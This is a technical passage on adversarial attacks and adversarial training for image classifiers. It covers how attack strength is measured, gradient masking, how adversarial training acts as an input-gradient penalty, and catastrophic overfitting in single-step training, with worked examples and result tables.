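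A score above 1 always means that the reference was not the best attack. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports a similar anomaly in success rates. Its attacks have an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Some also have a cap on how concentrated those changes can be. The cap only removes options, so the best capped perturbation cannot beat the best uncapped one. Some capped searches still succeeded more often than their uncapped reference, because neither search was exhaustive. In the same study, two single attacks succeeded on 96.2% and 95.7% of images, compared with 98.5% for the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack.

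PGD can also oscillate around a maximum without reaching it. In the earlier example, the loss peaks when the first pixel has risen by 0.1. With a step size of 0.08 and a budget of 0.2, PGD raises the pixel by 0.08, overshoots to 0.16, returns to 0.08 and keeps alternating between the two. PGD-50 stops at 0.16, where the pixel contributes 0.064 to the loss, compared with 0.096 at 0.08. Keeping the best perturbation found along the way recovers most of the missing loss, and smaller steps recover the rest.

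APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, shrinks its steps partly to avoid such cycles. Evidence on how much this helps is mixed. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) finds that APGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step size, and sometimes does worse. It also states that ensembles of attacks give only marginally tighter estimates of robust accuracy.

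### Distance from the best known attack

Instead of trusting one reference, researchers can run many attacks and compare each with the best result that any of them found. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, did this for 102 implementations of published attacks. They compared perturbation sizes and did not use loss increases:

1. Each attack tries to change the label of every image with as small a perturbation as possible, using at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model.
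2. For each image, the smallest successful perturbation from any attack becomes the best known distance.
3. Each attack's distances give a curve of robust accuracy against budget. The best known distances give a lower curve, which reaches zero at some budget ε₀.
4. The attack's optimality is (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*), where ρ is clean accuracy, A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀ and A* is the area under the best known curve.

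An attack scores 1 if it matches the best known distance on every image and 0 if it finds nothing within ε₀. For example, suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the best known distances are 2/255 and 8/255, which average 5/255. An attack that needs 4/255 and 8/255 has an average distance of 6/255. With ε₀ at 8/255, its optimality is (8 − 6)/(8 − 5), or 0.67.

An attack with a high success rate can still have low optimality. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, FGSM with no limit on its budget fooled the models on 97.6% of images, but its average optimality was only 62.9%. The best attack, a version of APGD that targets several wrong classes in turn, reached 97.6% optimality. No attack in the benchmark reached 100%, so different attacks found the smallest perturbation on different images.

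An attack's optimality depends on its implementation and settings as much as on its algorithm. One library's version of APGD scored 26% under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, while the original code scored 90.9%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the library's default of five random starts instead of one. The extra starts used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller perturbation budgets.

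Scionis and colleagues use the same formula to judge AutoAttack, which *AttackBench* had not scored as a whole. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so they ran it at about ten budgets per model and interpolated the curve. AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% under the ℓ∞ norm on 13 models trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Under the ℓ2 norm, its lowest score was 93.7%, on an ImageNet model. They also used 17 other models to select their own combinations of attacks. With 12,000 passes per image, these combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models under ℓ∞ and on 12 under ℓ2.

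These scores support using AutoAttack as a reference under ℓ∞, but they are relative to the attacks in the pool. If all the attacks miss a small perturbation, the best known distance is too large and every score is too high. Adding a better attack can lower the others' scores even if they perform the same as before.

Distance scores also measure something different from Li and Spratling's ratio. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation can stop as soon as the label changes, when the loss may have risen only moderately. It could have an optimality close to 1 and still provide weak training examples at a budget of 8/255. To know how strong an attack is during adversarial training, one has to measure how much it raises the loss at the training budget.

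### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is the most serious threat to a reference attack, because it can make the reference and the attack under test fail in the same way. Sometimes the gradient almost vanishes, as it did in the defence that Croce and Hein broke by rescaling the scores. In other cases the gradient is large, but following it soon leads the wrong way. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along the direction of the gradient for several CIFAR-10 networks. The loss rose quickly and stayed high in undefended networks, and rose much less in robust ones. In networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply near the image and then dropped, so a single large step could jump over the peak.

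Gomes uses four warning signs:

- An attack that sees only the model's outputs beats one that uses its gradients.
- An attack with no limit on its budget fails to reduce accuracy to zero, although it could turn every image plain grey.
- A larger budget does not reduce accuracy.
- A multi-step attack reduces accuracy far more than FGSM does.

A network that had undergone catastrophic overfitting showed the first and last of these signs. It classified 73% of test images correctly under FGSM and none under PGD. An attack that estimated gradients from the network's outputs alone reduced its accuracy to 2%.

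These tests can be slow, so Gomes looked for faster indicators and judged the FGSM–PGD cosine to be one of the two best. The table gives accuracies and cosines at a budget of 8/255. PGD used 25 steps to measure accuracy and 10 to compute the cosine. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published defences that Gomes identified as masking their gradients.

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD cosine |
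|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06 |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 73.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.07 |
| FGSM training, not collapsed | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% | 0.70 |
| PGD training | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 |

The cosine clearly separates the collapsed network from the two robust ones, but not from the ordinary ResNet-18, which has no defence to mask. It also falls as the budget grows, and was 0.58 at 16/255 for the PGD-trained network. Gomes adds that the cosine varies with the architecture, so each architecture needs its own robust network for comparison.

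The last two rows are the hardest case for practical effectiveness, because FGSM and PGD leave similar accuracies and FGSM could look nearly as good as PGD, its reference. AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for about another 30% of the images. The cosine is a partial warning sign, since it ranged from 0.65 to 0.77 for the nine other published defences that Gomes tested, but measuring how far PGD fell short requires a stronger attack.

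*AttackBench* includes a defence known to obscure its gradients. AutoAttack's FAB component eventually fooled this defence on 99.9% of images, but it needed such large perturbations that its optimality was only 0.6%. The same code had an optimality of 98.4% on an adversarially trained network. PGD with a fixed step size also scored lower on the defence with obscured gradients (81.9% compared with 97.3%), while the best version of APGD still reached 95.8%. A pool of attacks can therefore still be effective against a defence that masks its gradients, as long as one attack in the pool works. It is less certain that one will work when they all rely on gradients, as in *AttackBench*.

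### Small denominators, averages and negative values

Even with a good reference, the ratio is unstable for images on which the reference attack barely raises the loss. If PGD-50 raises the loss by 0.001 and the attack under test lowers it by 0.1, the ratio is −100. If the ratio is 0.9 on each of 999 other images, this one image lowers the average from 0.90 to 0.80. If both attacks leave the loss unchanged, as can happen when the gradient vanishes, the ratio is undefined.

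Dividing the average loss increase of the attack by that of the reference avoids most of this instability, but it measures something different, the share of the achievable loss increase that reaches the training objective. Suppose the reference raises the loss by 0.1 on one image and by 4 on another, and the attack under test raises it by 0.1 and 1. The ratios are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.63, while the ratio of the average increases is 0.27. The two results differ because Li and Spratling's formula averages the separate ratios and so weights both images equally, while the ratio of averages gives more weight to the image whose loss can increase more. Either figure can be moderate even when the attack works perfectly on some images and fails on others.

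A ratio below zero usually means that the attack made the image easier for the model. With a budget of 1.5 in the two-pixel example, FGSM lowers the loss by 2.25 while the best corner raises it by 8.25, giving a practical effectiveness of −0.27. Such perturbations also occur in real training. One of Gomes's networks, trained with FGSM at 16/255, classified 71% of clean test images correctly and 88.5% of those perturbed by FGSM at that budget. Replacing negative ratios with zero would hide this effect. The ratio can also be misleadingly high when the reference attack fails too. If both attacks lower the loss by 0.1, the ratio is 1, the same as for two attacks that find the worst perturbation.

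## Why adversarial training acts as a penalty on input gradients

The input gradient does not appear in the objective of adversarial training. It enters through the loss increase, because for any perturbation δ

L(x + δ) = L(x) + [L(x + δ) − L(x)]

A model that trains on perturbed images minimises its clean loss plus the loss the attack adds. This added loss acts as a regulariser, a term that discourages some property of the model other than its errors. If the loss is linear within the perturbation budget ε and the attack is the best possible, the added loss equals ε times the size of the input gradient.

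### The best attack on a linear loss

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive this for any way of measuring the budget. With g for the input gradient at the clean image, the steps are:

1. If the loss is linear within the budget, the loss increase equals the slope term g · δ.
2. The best attack makes g · δ as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖ at or below ε.
3. Scaling the budget scales this maximum by the same factor, so the maximum is ε times its value for a budget of 1. That value is called the dual norm of g, written ‖g‖* = max over ‖v‖ ≤ 1 of g · v.
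4. The loss under the best attack is therefore L(x) + ε‖g‖*.

The dual norm measures the gradient's size differently for each kind of budget. The table shows this for a two-pixel image with gradient (2, 1).

| Budget on δ | Best perturbation | Loss increase | Resulting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞: no pixel changes by more than ε | (ε, ε) | 3ε | ℓ1 norm: sum of absolute entries |
| ℓ2: length at most ε | (0.89ε, 0.45ε) | 2.24ε | ℓ2 norm: length of the gradient |
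| ℓ1: absolute changes sum to at most ε | (ε, 0) | 2ε | ℓ∞ norm: largest absolute entry |

The best attack under an ℓ∞ budget is FGSM, and under an ℓ2 budget it is a step along the gradient. An ℓ1 budget limits the total absolute change across all pixels, so the best attack changes only the pixel with the steepest slope. In general, an ℓp budget leads to an ℓq penalty on the input gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Roth and colleagues give the matching attack, which moves each pixel i in the direction of the sign of its gradient gᵢ, by an amount proportional to |gᵢ|^(q − 1).

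Adversarial training penalises input gradients because the attacker chooses the sign of each pixel's change. If random noise instead moves each pixel up or down by ε, the first-order change in the loss averages to zero over many draws. Training on such noise leaves only a second-order penalty, equal on average to ε²/2 times the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries.

How heavily the gradient counts depends on the training recipe. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss under FGSM. To first order, this gives

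½ L(x) + ½ [L(x) + ε‖g‖₁] = L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁

which is where the weight of ε/2 in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' result comes from. The min–max objective uses perturbed images only, so its weight is the full ε. Mixing in the clean loss has the same first-order effect as halving the budget.

ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties differ less in practice than their formulas suggest. A perturbation that moves all d pixels by ε has an ℓ2 length of √d · ε, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compare an ℓ∞ budget of ε with an ℓ2 budget of √d · ε. The two penalties are then equal if all the gradient's entries have the same size. Otherwise the ℓ1 penalty is smaller, by a factor equal to FGSM's cosine with the gradient, or about 0.80 for normally distributed entries. In the CIFAR-10 networks they trained, the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were almost perfectly proportional, and penalising either one lowered both.

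### How one training step changes the gradient

Li and Spratling reach a similar conclusion from the parameter update, without assuming that the attack is the best one. They treat the perturbation as a constant and take one product gᵢδᵢ at a time:

1. The parameter gradient of gᵢδᵢ is δᵢ∇θgᵢ.
2. Gradient descent with learning rate l changes the parameters by −lδᵢ∇θgᵢ.
3. This changes gᵢ by about −lδᵢ‖∇θgᵢ‖².

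The squared length cannot be negative, so gᵢ moves in the opposite direction to δᵢ. This moves gᵢ towards zero if the two have the same sign and away from zero if their signs differ. An attack that matches every sign therefore pulls every gradient entry towards zero. If gᵢ overshoots and changes sign, δᵢ also changes sign in the next attack and pulls gᵢ back.

The same reasoning applies to each Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ, with δᵢδⱼ in place of δᵢ. The earlier two-pixel loss has gradient (2, 1) and off-diagonal second derivatives of −3, with a budget of 1. Training on FGSM's perturbation (1, 1) lowers both slopes, but it also makes the second derivative more negative because δ₁δ₂ is positive, so the loss becomes more curved. Training on the best perturbation, (1, −1), reduces the first slope and the curvature but increases the second slope. Training on an attack therefore regularises the terms that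 raise the loss at its perturbation, and strengthens those that lower it because of gradient conflict.

Li and Spratling use the loss increase as an approximate measure of regularisation strength, assuming that larger gradients leave more to reduce. By this measure, a less effective attack regularises less. The measure is rough because the size of a penalty does not determine how strongly it changes the model. On a linear loss, FGSM pushes on every non-zero gradient entry with the same weight ε, however large the entry is. In the two-pixel example, FGSM's loss increase at a budget of 1 is zero, but the training step still changes both the slopes and the curvature.

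The sign-by-sign argument also leaves something out. All the gradient entries depend on the same parameters, so a step that lowers one product changes the other entries too. With the slope term as a whole, the change in gᵢ is about

−l Σⱼ δⱼ (∇θgᵢ · ∇θgⱼ)

Li and Spratling's argument covers only the term with j = i. On CIFAR-10 there are 3,071 other terms, each of which can be positive or negative. Suppose ∇θg₁ and ∇θg₂ have squared lengths of 1 and 5 and a dot product of −2, and the perturbation is (ε, ε). One step then raises g₁ by lε and lowers g₂ by 3lε. If g₁ and g₂ were both positive before the step, g₁ has grown even though its sign matched the perturbation's.

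The sum of the changes, each multiplied by its δᵢ, is −l‖Σⱼ δⱼ∇θgⱼ‖², which is never positive. In the example it is −2lε². So a small step on the slope term flattens the loss along the perturbation, although it may steepen it at individual pixels.

Even this holds only for the part of the update that comes from the slope term. The same step also lowers the clean loss, which can make the input gradient larger or smaller. The loss on perturbed images can therefore fall while the penalty grows, provided the clean loss falls by more than the penalty rises.

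### When the perturbation can be treated as a constant

Changing the parameters also changes δ, but training ignores this indirect effect. Envelope theorems, such as Danskin's theorem, give conditions under which ignoring it is correct. Intuitively, no small move within the budget increases the loss to first order at the worst perturbation, so it makes no difference how δ responds.

For FGSM, the indirect effect is zero because the perturbation depends only on the signs of the input gradient, and a small enough parameter change flips no sign unless an entry is exactly zero. Even where FGSM is a poor attack, the parameter gradient is therefore correct for the loss under FGSM, but that loss may be a poor approximation of the worst-case loss.

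PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to it, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out. If PGD stops at a local maximum, Mądry and colleagues propose restricting the attacker to a region where that point is the best available. The theorem then applies to training against this weaker attacker.

Even with a smooth loss and an exact maximum, the worst-case loss may have no gradient if several perturbations tie for worst. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) notes that Danskin's theorem in general yields only directional derivatives, which are rates of change along a chosen direction. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless inferred that a step against the parameter gradient at any one of the tied perturbations reduces the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial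 Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which such a step increases the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

This can happen with only two parameters. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and their parameter gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step of size t against (1, 2) lowers the loss at the first perturbation by 5t but raises it at the second by 3t, so the worst-case loss rises. A step against the average gradient, (1, 0), lowers both losses by t.

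Ties matter for the gradient penalty because the penalty pushes gradient entries towards zero, and when an entry is zero, raising or lowering that pixel has the same effect on a linear loss. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues found that their corrected method made robustness rise faster early in training on CIFAR-10. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why.

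### Explicit penalties

Training can also penalise the gradient directly. Drucker and LeCun proposed this in the early 1990s to improve generalisation, and called it double backpropagation. One backward pass computes the input gradient, and another differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the parameters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues find that, to first order, this method is equivalent to training against ℓ2 attacks, and an ℓ1 penalty is equivalent to training with FGSM.

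Adversarial training gets a similar result without the second differentiation. It evaluates the ordinary parameter gradient at x + δ, which differs from the parameter gradient at x by approximately the parameter gradient of g · δ. In effect, it replaces an exact derivative with a finite difference.

Other explicit penalties target curvature. Li and Spratling describe two of them:

- CURE (curvature regularisation) penalises the difference between the input gradients at the clean image and at an FGSM-like perturbation of it.
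- LLR (local linearity regularisation) searches within the budget for the point where the linear approximation of the loss is furthest out. It penalises the error there and also the size of the input gradient.

Both need double backpropagation, which takes a lot of computation. GradAlign, the penalty on the cosine between gradients at neighbouring points, needs it too. The table compares the quantities for the two-pixel loss, using the FGSM perturbation to compute the gradient difference.

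| Quantity | Budget 1 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, ε‖g‖₁ | 3 | 0.3 |
| Length of the gradient difference, as in CURE | 4.24 | 0.42 |
| Largest error of the linear approximation, as in LLR | 3 | 0.03 |
| Loss increase under FGSM | 0 | 0.27 |
| Loss increase under the best attack | 4 | 0.27 |

With a budget of 0.1, the gradient penalty is close to the loss increase from either attack. With a budget of 1, FGSM's slope and curvature terms cancel, so training against it adds nothing to the loss, even though all three explicit quantities are large. An explicit penalty penalises slope or curvature wherever it occurs, whereas adversarial training penalises only their sum along one perturbation, so a model can reduce the penalty by making the two offset each other.

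### Another use of the name

Li and Spratling call the effect of adversarial training on input gradients "adversarial gradient regularization", partly to distinguish it from explicit penalties. "Implicit gradient regularisation" is also the established name of a different effect, which concerns the gradient with respect to the parameters and involves no attack. Barrett and Dherin (2020) show in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* that this second effect comes from the finite step size of gradient descent.

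With infinitely small steps, gradient descent on a training loss E would follow a smooth curve known as the gradient flow. A real step of size h goes straight along the tangent and leaves this curve. Barrett and Dherin ask which other loss has a gradient flow that passes closer to where the step lands:

1. After time h, the gradient flow of E has moved the parameters by about −h∇θE + (h²/2)M∇θE, where M is the matrix of second derivatives of E with respect to the parameters.
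2. Gradient descent moves them by −h∇θE, so it lacks the second term.
3. Adding (h/4)‖∇θE‖² to the loss adds −(h/2)M∇θE to the velocity of the flow. Over time h this cancels the second term.

Gradient descent thus behaves as if it minimised E + (h/4)‖∇θE‖², with an error per step of order h³ instead of h². The extra term favours flat regions of parameter space, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. It is zero wherever the parameter gradient is zero, so it does not move the global minima of E and affects only which of them training reaches. But input gradients can still be large for individual images when the parameter gradient is zero.

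Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) confirmed the coefficient empirically in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. They measured how far the parameter updates deviated from gradient flow and fitted a penalty to explain the difference. Their other experiments cover early stopping, dropout and known explicit penalties. A comparable estimate for adversarial training would directly measure the size of the input-gradient penalty it imposes.

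The two effects can occur together, since adversarial training also takes finite steps. There is some mathematical connection between them as well. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) states a bound of the form

‖∇ₓL‖ ≤ k ‖∇θL‖

where k depends on the first layer's weights and on the inputs. The reason is easiest to see for one image x and a fully connected first layer with weights W. If u is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output, the input gradient is Wᵀu, while the gradient with respect to W has length ‖u‖‖x‖. A small parameter gradient means a small u, and hence a small input gradient unless W is large. But W changes during training, and the bound works in one direction only: a small input gradient does not imply a small parameter gradient. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which studies methods that attribute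 a model's prediction to particular pixels, describes the transfer from parameter gradients to input gradients as theoretically unclear, although the two are correlated in experiments.

### Tests of the equivalence at small and large budgets

If adversarial training closely approximates a gradient penalty, an explicit penalty should produce a similar model, and the number of attack steps should matter little. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested both predictions on CIFAR-10. They trained small convolutional networks with ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, with one-step attacks under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, and with seven-step PGD. They varied the strength of each method and plotted gradient size, vulnerability and clean accuracy against it.

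The curves for each penalty and its matching attack almost coincided. PGD training produced nearly the same curves as the one-step methods. A network's average gradient norm almost determined its vulnerability, regardless of how it had been trained. All these methods offered about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

The attack in these comparisons could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255. At the usual 8/255, curvature matters about six times as much relative to slope. The results therefore support the equivalence for small perturbations but do not test it for the larger perturbations that most studies of adversarial training use.

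In further experiments, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. The average ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew with the square root of the number of pixels, as their theory predicts for untrained networks. Stronger PGD training reduced this growth and eventually eliminated it, as a gradient penalty should. The attack in these experiments was even smaller, at 0.08% of the pixel range.

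At a perturbation size of 8/255, the prediction about one-step and multi-step attacks can fail completely. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and with PGD. The FGSM-trained network classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM but none under 20-step PGD, while the PGD-trained network classified 45.8% correctly under 20-step PGD. If both had received the same penalty on the same gradient, they should have been about equally robust.

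Roth and colleagues offer an equivalence that depends on the scores, not the loss. Their penalty is an operator norm of the Jacobian, the largest change in the scores that a perturbation of size 1 can cause if the network is linear. This norm generalises the dual norm: it is the largest dual norm of any class score's input gradient when we measure the change in the scores by the one that changes most. It is the Jacobian's largest singular value when we use ℓ2 lengths for both the perturbation and the change in the scores.

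Their proof requires the network to be exactly linear within the budget, so they measured how close to linear a seven-layer network was on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear up to about the training budget, even along adversarial directions, while normally trained ones did not. Networks trained with the singular-value penalty were as robust as adversarially trained ones, for this architecture and a larger residual network. The budget was the smallest at which almost all attacks on a normally trained model succeeded, so they did not choose it to test how far the equivalence extends.

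Adversarial training itself made the network more linear around the data, which helped create the conditions under which the training acts as a simple penalty. Neither method enlarged the network's linear regions around random points far from any image.

However, the loss is nonlinear even when the scores are linear. Suppose a two-class model scores the correct class 6 points above the other, and an attack reduces this lead by 8 points. The cross-entropy loss rises from 0.002 to 2.13. The slope at the clean image predicts a rise of only 0.02, because the model is almost certain of the correct class there and the loss gradient is close to zero. A penalty on the loss gradient at the clean image therefore barely reflects the model's vulnerability to this attack, whereas an operator norm of the scores and training on the perturbed image both account for it.

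The same effect may explain an apparently contradictory result in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, which reports that adversarial training shifts the distribution of average input-gradient norms upwards and leaves fewer examples with small gradients. Ordinary training can make a model nearly certain about its training images, which shrinks their loss gradients however steeply its scores change with the input. On unseen images, gradients are much smaller after adversarial training, as expected. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports an average ℓ1 norm of 3,892 for a normally trained ImageNet model and 37 for an adversarially trained one of the same architecture.

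### Penalising gradients on clean images alone

In the most demanding test of an explicit penalty, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer, an image classifier, on ImageNet with an ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient and no perturbed images. Both this model and its adversarially trained counterpart started from a normally trained network. Adversarial training used three-step PGD with the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255.

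| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty alone gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, with five passes through the network per batch instead of eight. At least for this kind of network, this accuracy is hard to reconcile with Roth and colleagues' view that input-gradient penalties do not protect sufficiently against iterative attacks.

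The shortfall grows with the budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as expected if curvature accounts for it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that the shortfall at the smaller budgets might be larger if adversarial training had used those budgets too.

The penalty was also heavier than first-order theory calls for. The training objective weighted the clean loss by 0.8 and the gradient term by 1.2, a ratio of 1.5, which to first order corresponds to adversarial training with a budget of 6/255. Increasing the ratio further, to the equivalent of about 9/255, raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48%, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points and still did not close the gap.

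How well the penalty worked depended on the network's activation function. ReLU has a kink at zero, whereas GeLU and SiLU are smooth and have a similar shape. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues varied the activation function in a ResNet-50 and trained each version with both methods. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
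|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% / 6.82% | 59.46% / 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% / 30.00% | 59.34% / 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% / 30.58% | 60.58% / 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to a smooth activation function raised robust accuracy by about 23 points under the gradient penalty and by one or two under adversarial training. Minimising the penalty requires the derivative of the input gradient. In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, and the derivative does not capture these jumps. Adversarial training only needs the loss at the perturbed image, which already includes the effect of any kinks between the original image and the perturbed one.

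The ReLU network's low clean accuracy suggests that training broke down, so the comparison does not show how robust a ReLU network with small gradients would be. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained ReLU networks successfully with gradient penalties, so kinks do not always cause such a failure, although they used smaller images and tested much smaller perturbations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training could collapse even with smooth activations unless they used an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate.

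The two methods also produced different gradients. Almost all the clean images that the adversarially trained Swin Transformer misclassified had large gradients, whereas many of those misclassified by the model trained with the penalty had small ones. The adversarially trained model's gradients had more entries close to zero, mainly in the green channel. Doubling the penalty on the green channel slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

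Properties other than the size of the gradient can also make a model robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another model so that the input gradients of its class scores followed the edges in each image, without penalising the size of those gradients. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, well below the other two methods but far above the 0% reached by ordinary training.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, find a similar limit on local penalties with a different method. A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as the same units stay active, so they use the pattern of active units to compute a few directions in which the network is sensitive. They then penalise its response along these directions without computing an input gradient. On MNIST, removing these directions from adversarial perturbations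 cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%.

Johnson and Rim's penalty matched three-step PGD training for perturbations up to 2% of the image's ℓ2 length, and 40-step PGD training up to 1.2%. PGD training was more robust to larger perturbations. Johnson and Rim think this is because these leave the region where the linear description holds, and they do not claim that the same thresholds apply to larger images.

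## How single-step training collapses when gradients stop agreeing

FGSM training relies on one gradient step finding a strong attack. As long as the step does so, the loss under FGSM is close to the worst-case loss, and lowering it reduces the input gradient. In catastrophic overfitting, the single step stops finding strong attacks partway through training. Further training still lowers the loss under FGSM, but this no longer makes the network robust.

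Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, through such a collapse on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so extra attack steps gained almost nothing. Around epoch 23, the following changed within about one epoch on the test images:

| Measure | Before | After |
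|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Local gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The network's local gradient alignment was 0.85 with random initial weights, and training later destroyed it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also prove that a very wide single-layer convolutional network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, however large the noise.

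### How a single filter can misalign the gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, trained with FGSM at a budget of 10/255. One filter became a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels and therefore amplifies noise. Its weights kept growing until the end of training, unlike those of the other three. Setting this filter to zero raised local gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

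The misalignment comes from the ReLU units. Suppose a network has a single filter, applied to many separate patches of the image, and every patch counts equally towards the score. A patch on which the filter is active adds the filter's weights to the input gradient, and any other patch adds nothing. The cosine between the gradients at the clean and the noisy image is then

n(both) / √(n(clean) · n(noisy))

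where each n is the number of patches on which the filter is active. On clean images the Laplace-like filter was mostly inactive, but a little noise switched it on for nearly half the patches. If it is active on 4 patches out of 100 in the clean image, on 49 in the noisy one and on 2 in both, the cosine is 2/√(4 · 49), or 0.14.

In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that the harmful change in a collapsed ResNet-18 was spread across the network. Restoring the fifth of the weight tensors that had changed most raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

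### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training lasts longer if the attack starts from a random point within the budget. They suggested that the random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer a simpler explanation, that it makes them shorter. Some pixels start too far from the edge of the budget to reach it, while others would overshoot the edge and are clipped. With the recommended step of 1.25ε, the typical change per pixel is about 0.89ε, or 7/255 for a budget of 8/255. This reduces the slope term by about an eighth and the curvature term by almost a quarter, so FGSM's linear approximation becomes more accurate.

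If random starts help because they shorten the perturbation, FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255 and no randomness should work equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the two, stopping training before any collapse. The shorter step reached 45.35% robust accuracy, close to the 45.60% with random starts, while FGSM at the full 8/255 reached 36.35%.

In another experiment, they made the perturbations in PGD training less diverse by pushing every pixel of the final perturbation to the edge of the budget, where FGSM's perturbations always lie. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They concluded that diverse perturbations are not crucial and that the important part is taking several steps to find a good one.

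Shortening the perturbation with a random start delays collapse to larger budgets but does not prevent it. Random starts raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255.

### Penalising the change in the gradient

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalises misalignment directly by adding λ(1 − A) to the loss under FGSM, where A is the local gradient alignment and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so it does not make the gradient smaller. Any reduction in the gradient's size must still come from the loss under FGSM, which can reduce it as long as the gradients agree.

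With GradAlign, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at budgets of up to 32/255, or when it ran for 200 epochs instead of 30. Robustness still declined slightly in longer runs, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion take as a sign that gradual robust overfitting is a separate problem. Double backpropagation made training take about three times as long as with FGSM alone, which uses up much of the time that single-step training was meant to save.

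Later studies found that the right strength for the GradAlign penalty varies. In *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, Park and Lee (2021) saw GradAlign collapse on a wider network at the recommended λ of 0.2 and had to raise it to 1.0. Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of λ on PathMNIST, a dataset of small images of colorectal tissue, and never got more than 8.65% accuracy under PGD-10. On ImageNet, by contrast, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so it did not need the penalty.

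Park and Lee propose a faster alternative that perturbs some hidden layers as well as the image. The backward pass that computes the input gradient also computes the gradient at every hidden layer, so the method takes about as long as FGSM. To first order, it penalises the ℓ1 norm of the gradient at each perturbed layer. They argue that this also reduces curvature, because the Hessian is roughly the outer product of the gradient with itself. But this approximation can only represent upward curvature, and FGSM fails where the loss bends downwards along the step, so the argument does not fully explain why the method prevents collapse.

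### Adversarial examples that lower the loss

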